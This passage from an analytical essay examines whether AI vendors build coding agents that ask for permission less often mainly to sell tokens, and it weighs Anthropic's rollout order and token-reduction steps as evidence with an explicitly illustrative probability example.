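Selling tokens, pleasing customers, reducing careless approvals and speeding up a vendor's own research are all reasons to build an agent that asks for permission less often, so we can infer little from such an agent about which reason mattered most to its vendor. Google also fits none of these explanations easily. It sells tokens, has its own AI researchers and competes with the other vendors, yet in September the default mode of its Antigravity CLI still asked before running most commands.

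The order of Anthropic's plans is more informative, but how much more depends on how likely that order was under each motive. Suppose someone begins with a 50% belief that Anthropic mainly wanted to sell more tokens. If a company with that motive had a 20% chance of starting with flat-fee plans, and a company with another motive had a 50% chance, the belief should fall to 29%. But if large customers' need for notice would have led almost any company to choose this order, the two chances might be 45% and 50%, and the belief should fall only to 47%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the strength of this evidence depends on whether large customers' need for notice determined the order.

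The motives can also coexist. A safety researcher may support auto mode because it blocks more dangerous commands, a product manager because users complain about prompts, and a finance director because long runs bring in money. Anthropic's August announcement included both safety results and a claim of higher output, and all three could have agreed with it.

### Evidence that would help

Anthropic could use the gap between August and November to look for evidence of a financial motive. It could compare token use by developers at Enterprise customers before and after auto mode became their default, and do the same at companies whose administrators had fixed the default at Manual mode. If use barely changed in either group, token sales were probably not a strong motive, unless Anthropic had expected a larger effect. If use rose sharply where the default changed, a financial motive would be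 more plausible, though not proven.

Other settings are also worth comparing across billing plans. If a vendor gave metered customers a more expensive default model than subscribers, or had the model reason longer on the same task, administrators' need for notice would not explain the difference. The vendor might say that businesses need better results, but it would have to show that the extra tokens improved the results.

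Knowing how the companies reward their product teams would also help. Bonuses tied to token use would be strong evidence of a revenue motive. Their absence would be weaker evidence against it, because employees who own shares benefit from higher revenue anyway. Records of rejected features could be even more useful, especially if a team had rejected a popular feature because it reduced token use.

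Vendors have taken several steps that reduce token use. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex used fewer tokens to reach its score on a coding benchmark than any earlier model. Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for its newest models. In auto mode, the reviewer's first check produces a single token, and the longer second check can reuse almost all of the text already processed for the first, according to Anthropic. OpenAI advises developers to shorten their prompts, which in a sample of its own tests cut total tokens by 41% to 66% and raised scores by roughly 10% to 15%. Rijo reported a 40% lower cost per task for Opus 5.5, which may be the largest saving for customers.

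These changes are evidence against the idea that vendors want agents to use as many tokens as possible. But a vendor that cares only about profit would also make many of them, because it pays for subscribers' tokens itself and metered customers can move to a cheaper rival. Shorter prompts and fewer tokens also make the agent faster.

Limits on metered use would be better evidence, because they can reduce revenue without making the product faster or cheaper to run. For example, a vendor could show the likely cost before a long run, stop an agent that keeps repeating itself, or set a spending cap for every new business account. Anthropic lets developers who build on Claude Code cap the cost of a run, but they have to set the cap themselves. If Anthropic set a cap by default, it would give up some revenue from the runs users are least likely to be watching.
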